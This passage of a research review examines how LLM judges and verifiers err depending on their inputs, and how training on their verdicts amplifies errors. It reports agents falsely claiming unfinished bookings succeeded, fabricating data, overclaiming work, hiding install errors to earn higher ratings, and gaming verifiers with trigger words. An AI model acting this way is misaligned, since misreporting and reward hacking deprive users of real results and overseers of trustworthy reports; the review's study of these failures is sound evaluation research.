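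| Source given to the judge | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the sentences nearest the claims (11%) | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except those sentences | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as with all of it |
| All of it, with numbered sentences and a required citation for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |

The judge found 98% as many errors with 11% of the source as with all of it, but it still found 94% as many when only the relevant sentences were removed. A judge that flags many statements will catch most errors whatever it reads. The relevant sentences mainly helped the judge recognise correct statements. The judge raised slightly more false alarms with the shortened source than with the full one, so the test missed the threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

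Selecting sentences this way can also miss evidence of omissions, because it starts from the claims in the answer. If a clinical note omits an allergy, no claim in the note leads to the sentence where the patient mentions it. A judge that has to catch omissions still needs the whole transcript, or a list of facts extracted from all of it.

Placing the right source among ten unrelated documents reduced the share of errors the judge found only from 92% to 87%. Replacing it with another question's source was much worse, raising false alarms to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 without any source and 7.5 with the right one. With the wrong source, the judge found more errors than it had without a source (76% instead of 61%), but apparently only because it objected to more of the text.

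Having the judge restate the source before grading didn't help either. On long documents, it reduced balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful. Requiring a citation was the easiest improvement to make, and it also lets a person check each complaint quickly.

### Metrics that receive the source but follow the reference

Hybrid translation metrics could in principle check the candidate against the source and use the reference only as a guide. Gain and colleagues tested this with 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions. They scored each translation g with its own source s and reference r, then replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated sentence (s′ or r′). For a metric M, the two drops are

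Δ_source = M(s, g, r) − M(s′, g, r),

Δ_reference = M(s, g, r) − M(s, g, r′).

The ratio Δ_reference ÷ Δ_source is above 1 if the metric reacts more to the reference.

| Metric | Original inputs | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 10.4 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

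COMET reacted more to the reference than to the source in 99.5% of cases. XCOMET, whose training includes finding specific errors, used the source much more, but it still reacted more to the reference in 96% of cases. MetricX's results depended on the direction of translation. Into English, replacing the reference did 1.68 times as much damage as replacing the source. Out of English, the damage was about equal, with a ratio of 0.99. MetricX may rely on whichever text is in English, but Gain and colleagues can't confirm this because every language pair in the test included English.

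The ratio alone doesn't prove that a metric misuses the source. Metrics learn from matched sets of source, translation and reference, which hardly ever include an unrelated source. A real reference is more likely to have a wrong name or a missing "not" than to describe a different event. Wholesale replacement is therefore an extreme test, like the random answer keys that Lee and colleagues gave their judges, and it can't show how often a metric is wrong in ordinary use.

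A low ratio wouldn't prove that a metric uses the source well either. A metric could react strongly to an unrelated source just by detecting a change of topic, and still miss the difference between "marzo" and "mayo". Gain and colleagues warn against increasing a metric's sensitivity to the source for its own sake.

COMET's actual scores are stronger evidence than the ratio. A metric that checked the source would give a translation a very low score when it was paired with an unrelated source sentence. COMET gave such translations 0.84, only slightly less than they received with the right source. It also halved the score of a good translation when the source matched but the reference didn't. Whatever the cause, COMET's score mostly measures agreement with the reference. XCOMET and MetricX make substantial use of the source, so this criticism applies to them much less.

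### Evidence that references still help

Developers still have reason to keep references. The title of the 2025 WMT report ends with "References Still Help", and the report's results mostly support that. The best three evaluators at segment level were YiSi-1 (0.558), chrF (0.554) and BERTScore (0.553), all of which compare the candidate with a reference and don't use the source. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and write that it needs further analysis.

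The organisers also tested 12 general language models as judges. On the language pairs with references, their segment-level scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.489. But these models received no reference, so they differ from chrF in both the type of judge and its inputs. Evaluators entered in two versions allow a closer comparison. TASER, for example, has OpenAI's o3 reason about each translation before scoring it.

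| Evaluator | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25 without a reference | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| MetricX-25 with a reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| TASER without a reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| TASER with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |

Both evaluators did better with references at both levels. References probably don't explain all of TASER's large gain at segment level. Two of the year's language pairs, English–Italian and English–Maasai, had no references, but TASER's developers submitted scores from both versions for them. The version designed for references still led by 0.528 to 0.493. Some other difference between the two versions must account for that lead, and it may account for much of the lead elsewhere. MetricX's smaller gain of 0.015 may be a more realistic estimate of how much references help.

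References may also have been more useful than usual that year, because some target languages, such as Bhojpuri, had little training data. A model that handles a language poorly can still detect names, numbers and phrases that a candidate shares with a good translation.

Language-model judges can do worse when they also see the source. *Lost in the Source Language* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this. According to Gain and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better of two translation systems 89.1% of the time when given the translation and a reference, and 87.6% when also given the source. Its agreement with people on individual segments also fell, and several open models behaved similarly. The 1.5-point drop is small and GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with a newer model on German and Russian.

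Gain and colleagues reply that these results show a weakness in the judges. Current models are better at comparing two sentences in one language than at comparing sentences across languages, and removing the source would only hide this. They add that a judge can predict average human ratings well and still fail on the sentences where the reference is misleading.

That is a good reason to test judges on such sentences separately, but the correlations still matter. WMT's annotators work from the source, so if a reference brings a metric's scores closer to theirs, it is probably helping the metric detect real differences in quality, at least on typical text. A developer ranking translation systems can reasonably use such a metric, but a hospital trying to prevent a particular mistranslation has more reason to insist on a judge that reads the Spanish source.

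### When to give the judge a reference

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many acceptable outputs. This fits their two experiments and much of the other evidence. If the question is who won a football award, for example, any answer that differs in substance from a correct key is wrong, so a judge can find the error without searching a long passage.

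A news summary is the opposite case, though its reference can still show what one writer considered important. That is why adding ROUGE-1 to a language model's score improved its ranking of summaries for relevance in Gigant and colleagues' tests. But giving Gemini a reference along with the article made it worse at checking facts. A developer could have one judge check each statement against the article and another compare the summary's coverage with the reference.

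Translation falls between these cases. A good reference contains nearly all of the source's content, so a claim in the candidate that the reference lacks is suspicious, but the reference gives only one wording and one reading of anything ambiguous. A reference is most useful to a judge that can recognise paraphrases but is weak in the source language. Gain and colleagues suggest that a language-model judge should assess the candidate against the source before receiving the reference. In the aspirin example, the judge would record that the Spanish has "mayo" before it saw the translator's "March", and a person could then check why the two disagree.

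## Judging images, records and actions from written descriptions

A text-only judge can take the Spanish hospital note as input, but it can't look at a photograph or watch a software agent book a flight. It needs a written description of the image or event, which serves as its reference.

It matters who writes the description. Someone outside the test may caption a photograph badly, but their mistakes usually have little to do with whether the system under test described it correctly. When an agent reports on its own work, errors in the report are closely connected to errors in the work. An agent that wrongly believes it has booked a flight will also report that it has, so the evidence is least reliable when the agent has failed. The agent also decides what to leave out, and training can teach it to look good to a judge who sees only part of what it did.

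### Checking objects against captions

Researchers have long used captions to check whether a model describes objects that aren't in a photograph. An early metric, CHAIR (2018), could recognise only a fixed list of objects and their synonyms. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, replaced the list with a language model. ALOHa works in three steps:

1. The language model extracts the objects from the candidate description and from human captions of the same photograph. An object detector adds whatever it recognises in the photograph to the reference list.
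2. A second model converts each object's name into a vector, which allows a program to measure how similar two names are.
3. The program pairs the candidate's objects with reference objects to make the total similarity as high as possible. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner, and the description's score is the lowest of these.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a beach, waves and a distant lighthouse. The captions mention the dog, the beach and the waves, and the detector misses the lighthouse. The candidate description is "A dog runs along a beach below a lighthouse". "Dog" and "beach" both score 1, but the best remaining match for "lighthouse" is "waves", with a similarity of perhaps 0.2. The whole description therefore scores 0.2, the same as if the model had invented the lighthouse.

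Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that the captions have to cover the important details, and that when they don't, ALOHa does worse than metrics that compare the text with the image directly. The detector is the only part of ALOHa that uses the photograph, and it helped little. On descriptions with known errors, ALOHa picked out a wrong detail 20.3% of the time with the detector and 19.6% without it, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. Some of the errors concerned actions or relationships, which ALOHa can't detect by matching objects.

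ALOHa can also wrongly accept invented objects. It gave an invented electric guitar a high score because the reference included an acoustic one. It ignores objects that the candidate marks as uncertain, such as "possibly a Frisbee", which is fair to a cautious writer but means that an invented object isn't penalized if it is hedged.

### A judge that reads twelve-word captions

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often answer confidently even when the image is blank or belongs to a different question. Researchers call such an answer a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline to answer in these cases. The researchers tested each question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same type (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and an image of a different type.

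The judge, GPT-5.5, read the question, the model's response and a caption of the image the model had received. It counted a response to a blank or wrong image as a mirage unless the response acknowledged the problem or described what the image really showed.

The study used 19,340 captions. The 4,751 blank images shared one fixed caption, and another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote the other 14,589. It was instructed to name the type of image and its main subject in at most twelve words, without any finding, diagnosis or text from the image. For 8,071 of the images, its input also included other questions and answers about the same image. One author checked 300 captions. Because some images appeared more than once, this covered 1,063 of the 14,589, or about 7%, and nobody checked the rest.

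An evaluator can tell from a caption such as "frontal chest X-ray" that a response about a bar chart is about the wrong image, but not whether a response that reports fluid in the left lung is correct, because the captioner had instructions to leave out findings. The researchers measured accuracy separately by comparing answers with an answer key.

For the narrower question of mirages, the captions worked almost as well as the images. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict with either one on 97.9% of 12,000 responses to blank or wrong images. Agreement was lowest, at 95.5%, for wrong images of the same type, which short captions distinguish least well. The high agreement also eases a concern about independence, since the captioner and the models in this comparison all came from the Qwen family.

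The judge did less well when compared with human labels. In a sample of 420 responses, weighted to represent the full set, it found 96% of the mirages that people had identified, but 40% of its mirage verdicts were wrong. These figures imply that it wrongly labeled about 21% of the other responses as mirages. Some of the disagreement arose because the judge counted gibberish as a mirage and the human standard did not.

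According to the study's main text, the human labels preserve the ranking of the five model versions in this check, but the appendix contradicts this. People found the most mirages in the original model (39%), while the judge ranked two of the trained versions as worse than the original. Both found far fewer mirages in the recommended version than in the original, so the main result still holds.

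### Judges that see the image

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song et al., 2025) compared judges given an image with metrics given only a human description of it. People made over 6,000 choices between two detailed descriptions of the same photograph, with ties allowed. The table shows how often each evaluator matched the human choices and how well its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking.

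| Evaluator | Sees the image | Uses a human description | Same choice as people | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | No | Yes | 47.4% | 0.42 |
| METEOR | No | Yes | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| VDC-Score, which uses a language model | No | Yes | 55.7% | 0.89 |
| CLIPScore | Yes | No | 32.5% | −0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 62.7% | 0.94 |

People agreed with each other 68.3% of the time, so GPT-4o was fairly close to the practical limit. CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between an image and a text, did worst even though it uses the image. Choosing the longer description matched people's judgments 58.5% of the time, more often than any of the three metrics that relied on the human description.

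Judges that see the image can still favour their own writing. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score the captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, they found that all 12 judges favoured their own captions, with or without human references. The adjusted scores are relative, so they don't measure how many points the bias adds.

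### Records with missing entries

A record can mislead a judge by leaving something out. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. Newer RFCs often replace older ones, and the publisher's index lists the replacements. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old document after it had been replaced. They also wrote correct answers for comparison, including some that cited the old document for a date when it was still in force.

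Four judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that announced the replacement. In some runs they also received a line from an amendment record. The researchers had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. A judge earned credit only if it objected to the cited document because a newer one had replaced it. The table gives the number of wrong answers each judge caught out of those 24.

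| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and the judges raised no objection to most of the answers they missed. The statement "No replacement recorded" was true but did nearly as much harm as "in force". A second random set of deletions gave similar results, although the two sets overlapped and covered only 36 replacements in total.

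Lee and colleagues had found the opposite with absurd answer keys, which judges often did not follow, possibly because judges have stronger priors about famous people than about which internet standard is current.

The warning about gaps restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but it brought back false alarms. From the documents alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 older RFCs that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced. With the record it flagged none, and with the warning added it flagged 8 again. It seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other.

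Trusting the record is often reasonable. With a complete record, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 wrong answers, and a simple lookup would do the same. Deleting half the entries is a severe test. At the rates above, if only 10% of entries were missing, GPT-5.5 would catch about 94% of wrong answers, compared with 96% from the documents alone, and it would avoid the false alarms.

Scoring the reasons mattered most for correct answers. With only the documents, Claude objected to 19 of the 48 answers that correctly cited the newer RFC, but never because it thought the citation was out of date. Counting only flags would have made it look as if Claude wrongly rejected 40% of current citations. The researchers later let judges report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases and the others in at most 3, so at least one judge could often detect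 the problem but hadn't mentioned it under the original format.

### A booking that isn't in the database

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on 3 May. The agent finds the flight and calls the booking tool, which returns a payment error. The agent doesn't try again, but replies, "Your flight to Lisbon is booked." The airline's database contains no booking.

| What the judge receives | Evidence about the booking | Verdict |
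|---|---|---|
| The request and the reply | The agent's claim | Pass |
| The full transcript | A payment error, with no successful attempt after it | Fail, if the judge notices the error |
| The bookings database | No entry for the user | Fail |

The judge in the first row receives the same text as it would after a successful booking, so a better model wouldn't help, as in the hospital files. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found false claims of success in tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test that checks the final state of a database. Agents failed in 393 of 1,797 airline runs and claimed success in 45% of those failures.

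The agent's claims can also appear outside its reply. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported a flight booking as complete without checking the page. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed". A judge that checked the calendar for independent evidence would have found only the agent's own claim.

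### Replies and transcripts compared with the final state

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured both kinds of error on a simulated support desk where the correct handling of every case was known. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and a program created 300 faulty runs by changing one step in each. In 125 of these the final state was wrong, for example because the customer received the wrong refund. In the other 175 the final state was right, but the agent had made a mistake along the way or added a false promise to its reply.

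The same model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged the runs twice. It first saw only the request and the reply, then saw every step, with instructions to check each one. The first row of the table follows from the definitions of the faults.

| Evaluator | Wrong final states missed | Other faults missed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads the reply | 16% | 55% | 33% |
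| Judge that reads every step | 2% | 23% | 0% |

The judge that read only the reply seems to have caught 84% of the wrong final states, but much of this was luck. Many of the faults left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged those runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

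Δ was only 0.39 for wrong final states and 0.05 for the other faults.

The judge could read every step and still fail to check the reply. Fifty replies each contained one of four invented promises, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the case. The judge caught one promise all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined.

Its advantage was also less clear when a real model ran the support desk. In 60 runs, a rule-based checker found 13 faults, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The judge that read replies missed 2 of the 13 (15%) and flagged 18 of the other 47 runs (38%). The judge that read every step missed 7 of the 13 (54%) and flagged 4 of the 47 (9%). In all 7, the agent had looked up the order and stopped, but its reply sounded as if it had solved the problem. The sample is small, and the same model acted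 as both agent and judge.

Advani also found that judges reading transcripts were poor at detecting false claims of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, giving a false success a more suspicious score than a real one 64% of the time when Advani removed the agent's closing message and 58% of the time when the message was included. Guessing would give 50%. Removing the message helped four of the five judges, all of which date from 2024 or 2025.

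When the best judge flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it missed 87% of the false successes, and the published figures imply that it flagged about 8% of the real successes. Advani contrasts this with a simple word-frequency classifier, which missed only 28% of the false successes. The comparison is unfair because the same figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test set and 7% of the classifier's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of runs would miss 78% of the false successes. The classifier still did better on the measure that doesn't depend on the share of false successes, scoring about 83% compared with the judge's 64%.

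Grading only a system's replies makes the system look better than it is. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, this grading overstated the success rates of four systems by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

### Evidence the agent didn't write

Checking the final state avoids relying on the agent's own report, but such checks can be too strict. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an agent that completed a request to create a routine although the database looked the same before and after, so a check that required a change would have failed the agent.

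A judge with access to the database also has to query the right table. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had to analyse a company's current employees, but it created a table of 12 invented records and analysed those instead. One judge queried the original table, found 240,124 current employees and exposed the fabrication. When the researchers added a biasing cue to the prompt, the judge counted the 12 records in the agent's table and never queried the original.

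Screenshots are another form of evidence that the agent doesn't write. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 attempts by agents to complete tasks on a phone. The best judge, which saw the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots, agreed with human verdicts 90.9% of the time. In a test with three screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for one model and not at all for another. The human graders also worked from what the phone displayed, so they too could have missed changes that never appeared on the screen.

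An automatic log can make an agent's report easier to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a program records which files an agent has opened, and a judge compares this list with the agent's report. If the agent claims to have read every file in full but did not open all of them, the judge marks the report as an overclaim.

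## What happens when systems are trained or revised on such verdicts

A judge that errs at a fixed rate does limited harm if it only reports a score. The harm grows when developers use its verdicts to change the system it judges, because the system then produces more of whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers.

Suppose a translation system writes 100 translations of hospital notes. Fifty are correct and 50 are wrong. The judge always catches the errors in 45 of the wrong ones, but it always accepts the other five, which replace a difficult passage with the false statement "Medication is unchanged". Its false-acceptance rate is therefore 10%. It also rejects one correct translation in five because of its wording.

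Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of output by its chance of acceptance, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After one round, the obvious errors are gone and 89% of the output is correct. But the judge accepts the stock sentence every time and a correct translation only 80% of the time, so the ratio of stock sentences to correct translations grows by a quarter each round. The stock sentence makes up 48% of the output after 10 rounds and 90% after 20. The judge hasn't changed, but its false-acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 100% because the only errors left are those it can't detect.

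Real training is less tidy than this example, but it shows that an error is dangerous when the system can repeat it reliably and the judge scores it above correct work. If the stock sentence passed only half the time, training would favor correct translations.

### Rating the log instead of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, a program learns to predict their ratings, and training changes the system to raise those ratings. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when the people see only part of what the system did. Their model has five steps:

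1. The system acts, producing a sequence of events s with a true value G(s) to the person.
2. The person sees only the observations O(s), such as a log file.
3. From these, the person forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence that could have happened.
4. The person rates the log by its expected value under that belief and usually prefers the log with the higher rating.
5. Training selects the policy, or rule for choosing actions, whose logs get the highest average rating.

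The rating of a sequence is therefore

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum runs over every sequence s′ the person considers possible. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error is max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. Suppose the person dislikes hidden failures enough to subtract another point for them.

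If the log confirms only that the drivers were installed, the assistant may have stopped there (a total of 1) or hidden a CUDA failure (−5). A person who considers these equally likely rates the log at −2. A log with a visible CUDA failure gets −4, so hiding the failure earns a higher rating. The averages below assume that CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| Policy | True value | Rating |
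|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last policy, which the person overestimates by 1.5 points on average. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the selected policy has both a higher rating and a larger overestimation error than the best policy. To prevent it here, the person would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

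Such strong suspicion can instead train the assistant to attempt installations it should skip. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But a person who is 90% sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure rates stopping at −4.4. The same person rates attempting the installation and logging the likely failure at −2.5, so training selects the attempt.

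### When needless logs pay

In another example, an assistant can install NumPy, a Python package whose installer normally reports only failures. A successful installation earns 5 points and a failed one loses 1. The assistant can request a long log that proves success, but suppose having to read it subtracts 1 point for the person. If the installation works half the time, installing quietly averages 2 points, installing with the long log averages 1.5, and skipping NumPy scores 0.

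A distrustful person might think a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning success. That person would rate the quiet installation −0.25, skipping NumPy 0.5, and the long log 1.5, so training selects the long log. This is overjustification, in which a policy lowers the underestimation error at the expense of true value. A trusting person, who thinks silence has a 90% chance of meaning success, would rate skipping NumPy 4.5, far higher than the other options.

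The quiet installation is never the best option, whatever the level of trust, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log as a successful quiet installation and carries no risk of a visible failure.

The general theorem follows from the identity that a policy's average rating equals its true value plus its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. If training selects a policy with a higher rating but a lower true value than the best policy, the selected policy must have more overestimation error than the best one, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation error, which is overjustification, or both.

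The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest rating. It also assumes a single person with fixed preferences who rates logs by expected value. It doesn't predict whether ratings and true value will diverge in a particular deployed model, or by how much. "Deceptive" refers to the effect on the person's beliefs, so the theorem isn't evidence that a model intends to deceive anyone.

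Some of the assumptions are pessimistic. A perfect reasoner who knew the assistant's policy would give correct ratings on average, so people who learn a system's habits may be harder to mislead. The assumption that the assistant can't write its own report is optimistic, since the agent that announced a flight it hadn't booked did write its own.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory only on simulations of these two examples, with a synthetic rater. When they gave the learning program the rater's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. They attribute one of the three to luck, because in the CUDA example even knowing those beliefs perfectly isn't enough to determine what the rater wants.

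### Rewards from an imperfect verifier

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the human rater with an answer verifier, which gives a reward of 1 if it accepts an answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and the verifier has a false-acceptance rate a and a false-rejection rate b. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so the expected reward is

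p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

Suppose an evaluator accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, and each accepted answer earns a reward of 1. A model that is correct with probability p then has an expected reward of a + Jp, where J = 1 − a − b is how much more reward a right answer earns than a wrong one on average. The a term is the same however good the model is, so it doesn't affect which answers training favours. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7. Improving the model from 50% to 60% correct then raises its expected reward from 0.45 to 0.52, a gain of 0.07 instead of the 0.10 it would get from an evaluator that made no errors. If J is zero, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and if J is negative, training favours wrong ones.

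The usual training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Subtracting the average removes the constant a and leaves a signal proportional to J. GRPO then rescales this signal by dividing it by the spread of the scores. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

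False rejections do the most damage on hard questions. Suppose a model gets a question right 10% of the time and answers it eight times. With a perfect verifier, the chance that at least one answer earns a reward is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). If the verifier rejects 40% of correct answers at random, the chance falls to 39% (1 − 0.94⁸).

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and their effects on training. The table gives three of the measured error rates, with J calculated from them.

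| Verifier | False rejections | False acceptances | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The first two rows use the same mathematics test. The last row comes from a different set, whose wrong answers researchers created artificially, so it isn't directly comparable. Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics, and accepted only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

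### How much noise training tolerates

In some experiments, verifier errors appear to do little harm. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Random errors partly cancel out over many answers, so a weak signal can still improve the model. When the researchers reversed half the rewards, making J zero, the model didn't learn, as the formula predicts.

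Other results fit the formula less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of rewards reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. The kind of error matters too. In a programming experiment with J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

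Errors do much more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. In one arithmetic experiment, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The stock sentence would similarly lose if it passed only half the time.

The same thing has happened with errors nobody planted. Some language-model judges accept an empty phrase that sounds like the start of a solution. After training against such a judge, one model replied "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers the judge accepted.

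Gupta and Joshi conclude that a model's ability to find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. This explains most of the apparent conflict between the studies, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Gains on a test the model may have already seen can also be misleading. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could complete 55% of the problems when given 60% of their text. A higher score after training with a noisy verifier is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was good enough.

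### Recovering rejected answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce false rejections during training. They had two language models recheck 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and the two models agreed that 38.5% were correct. A manual review of 200 of these answers found one mistake.

The checker's errors also left many questions without a useful signal. Early in training, it found no correct answer among the eight attempts on about 50% of questions, while the language models found none on only 35%.

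Checking every answer with large models would take a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small one, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. This added 6% to the compute used in training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with each setup.

| Test | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
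| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a test the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 2.8 points on average, or 1.6 without HardVerify-Math. The training questions were also ones on which the rule-based checker had rejected correct answers. TinyV clearly helps with such questions, but there is much less evidence that it makes a model better at mathematics in general.

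An add-on like this can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it may also let more wrong answers through. Suppose the original checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, so J is 0.80. If the add-on accepts four fifths of the correct answers that the checker rejected, but also 5% of wrong answers, J rises to 0.91. The change is worthwhile if the new errors are random, but may not be if the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the add-on accepts. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false-acceptance rate is unreported.

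Some checks, such as program tests, have the opposite weakness. A program that fails a correct test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 67% of the programs that passed public tests were wrong. They therefore trained models to avoid rejected answers, without reinforcing accepted ones. Across programming, logic and mathematics tests, one model trained this way solved an average of 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 48.9% when trained with GRPO. For another model, the figures were 52.1% and 48.3%. The method would work poorly with answer keys, because correct answers often fail to match them.

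### Revising an answer on bad feedback

Bad verdicts can do damage even without training, because many systems revise drafts in response to a judge's criticism. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when the judge in such a system doesn't have the source.

The main test used 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. A judge criticised each response, the model that wrote it revised it, and the program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revised responses met. The model could always see the original instruction, but in one condition the judge saw only the response. Similar tests covered question answering and school mathematics.

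| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Verdict from a correct checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

For instruction following, the source is the instruction, and the correct checker gave the model a true list of the requirements it had missed. Complaints from the judge that had not seen the instruction led the model to break many more requirements. When told only to revise, the model fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. With that judge's complaints, it fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else.

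On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

A judge that doesn't know the task at all is an extreme case. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, which a developer might put in a separate system prompt. The pass rate still fell by 8 points, to about 14 points below that of the model told only to revise.

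The other two tasks don't support the conclusion that bad feedback is worse than none. On question answering, the judge without the source did about as much harm as the bare instruction to revise, with a difference within noise. In mathematics, the bare instruction was by far the worst option. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check whether it followed an instruction by rereading it, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so pressure to revise leads it to change correct answers.

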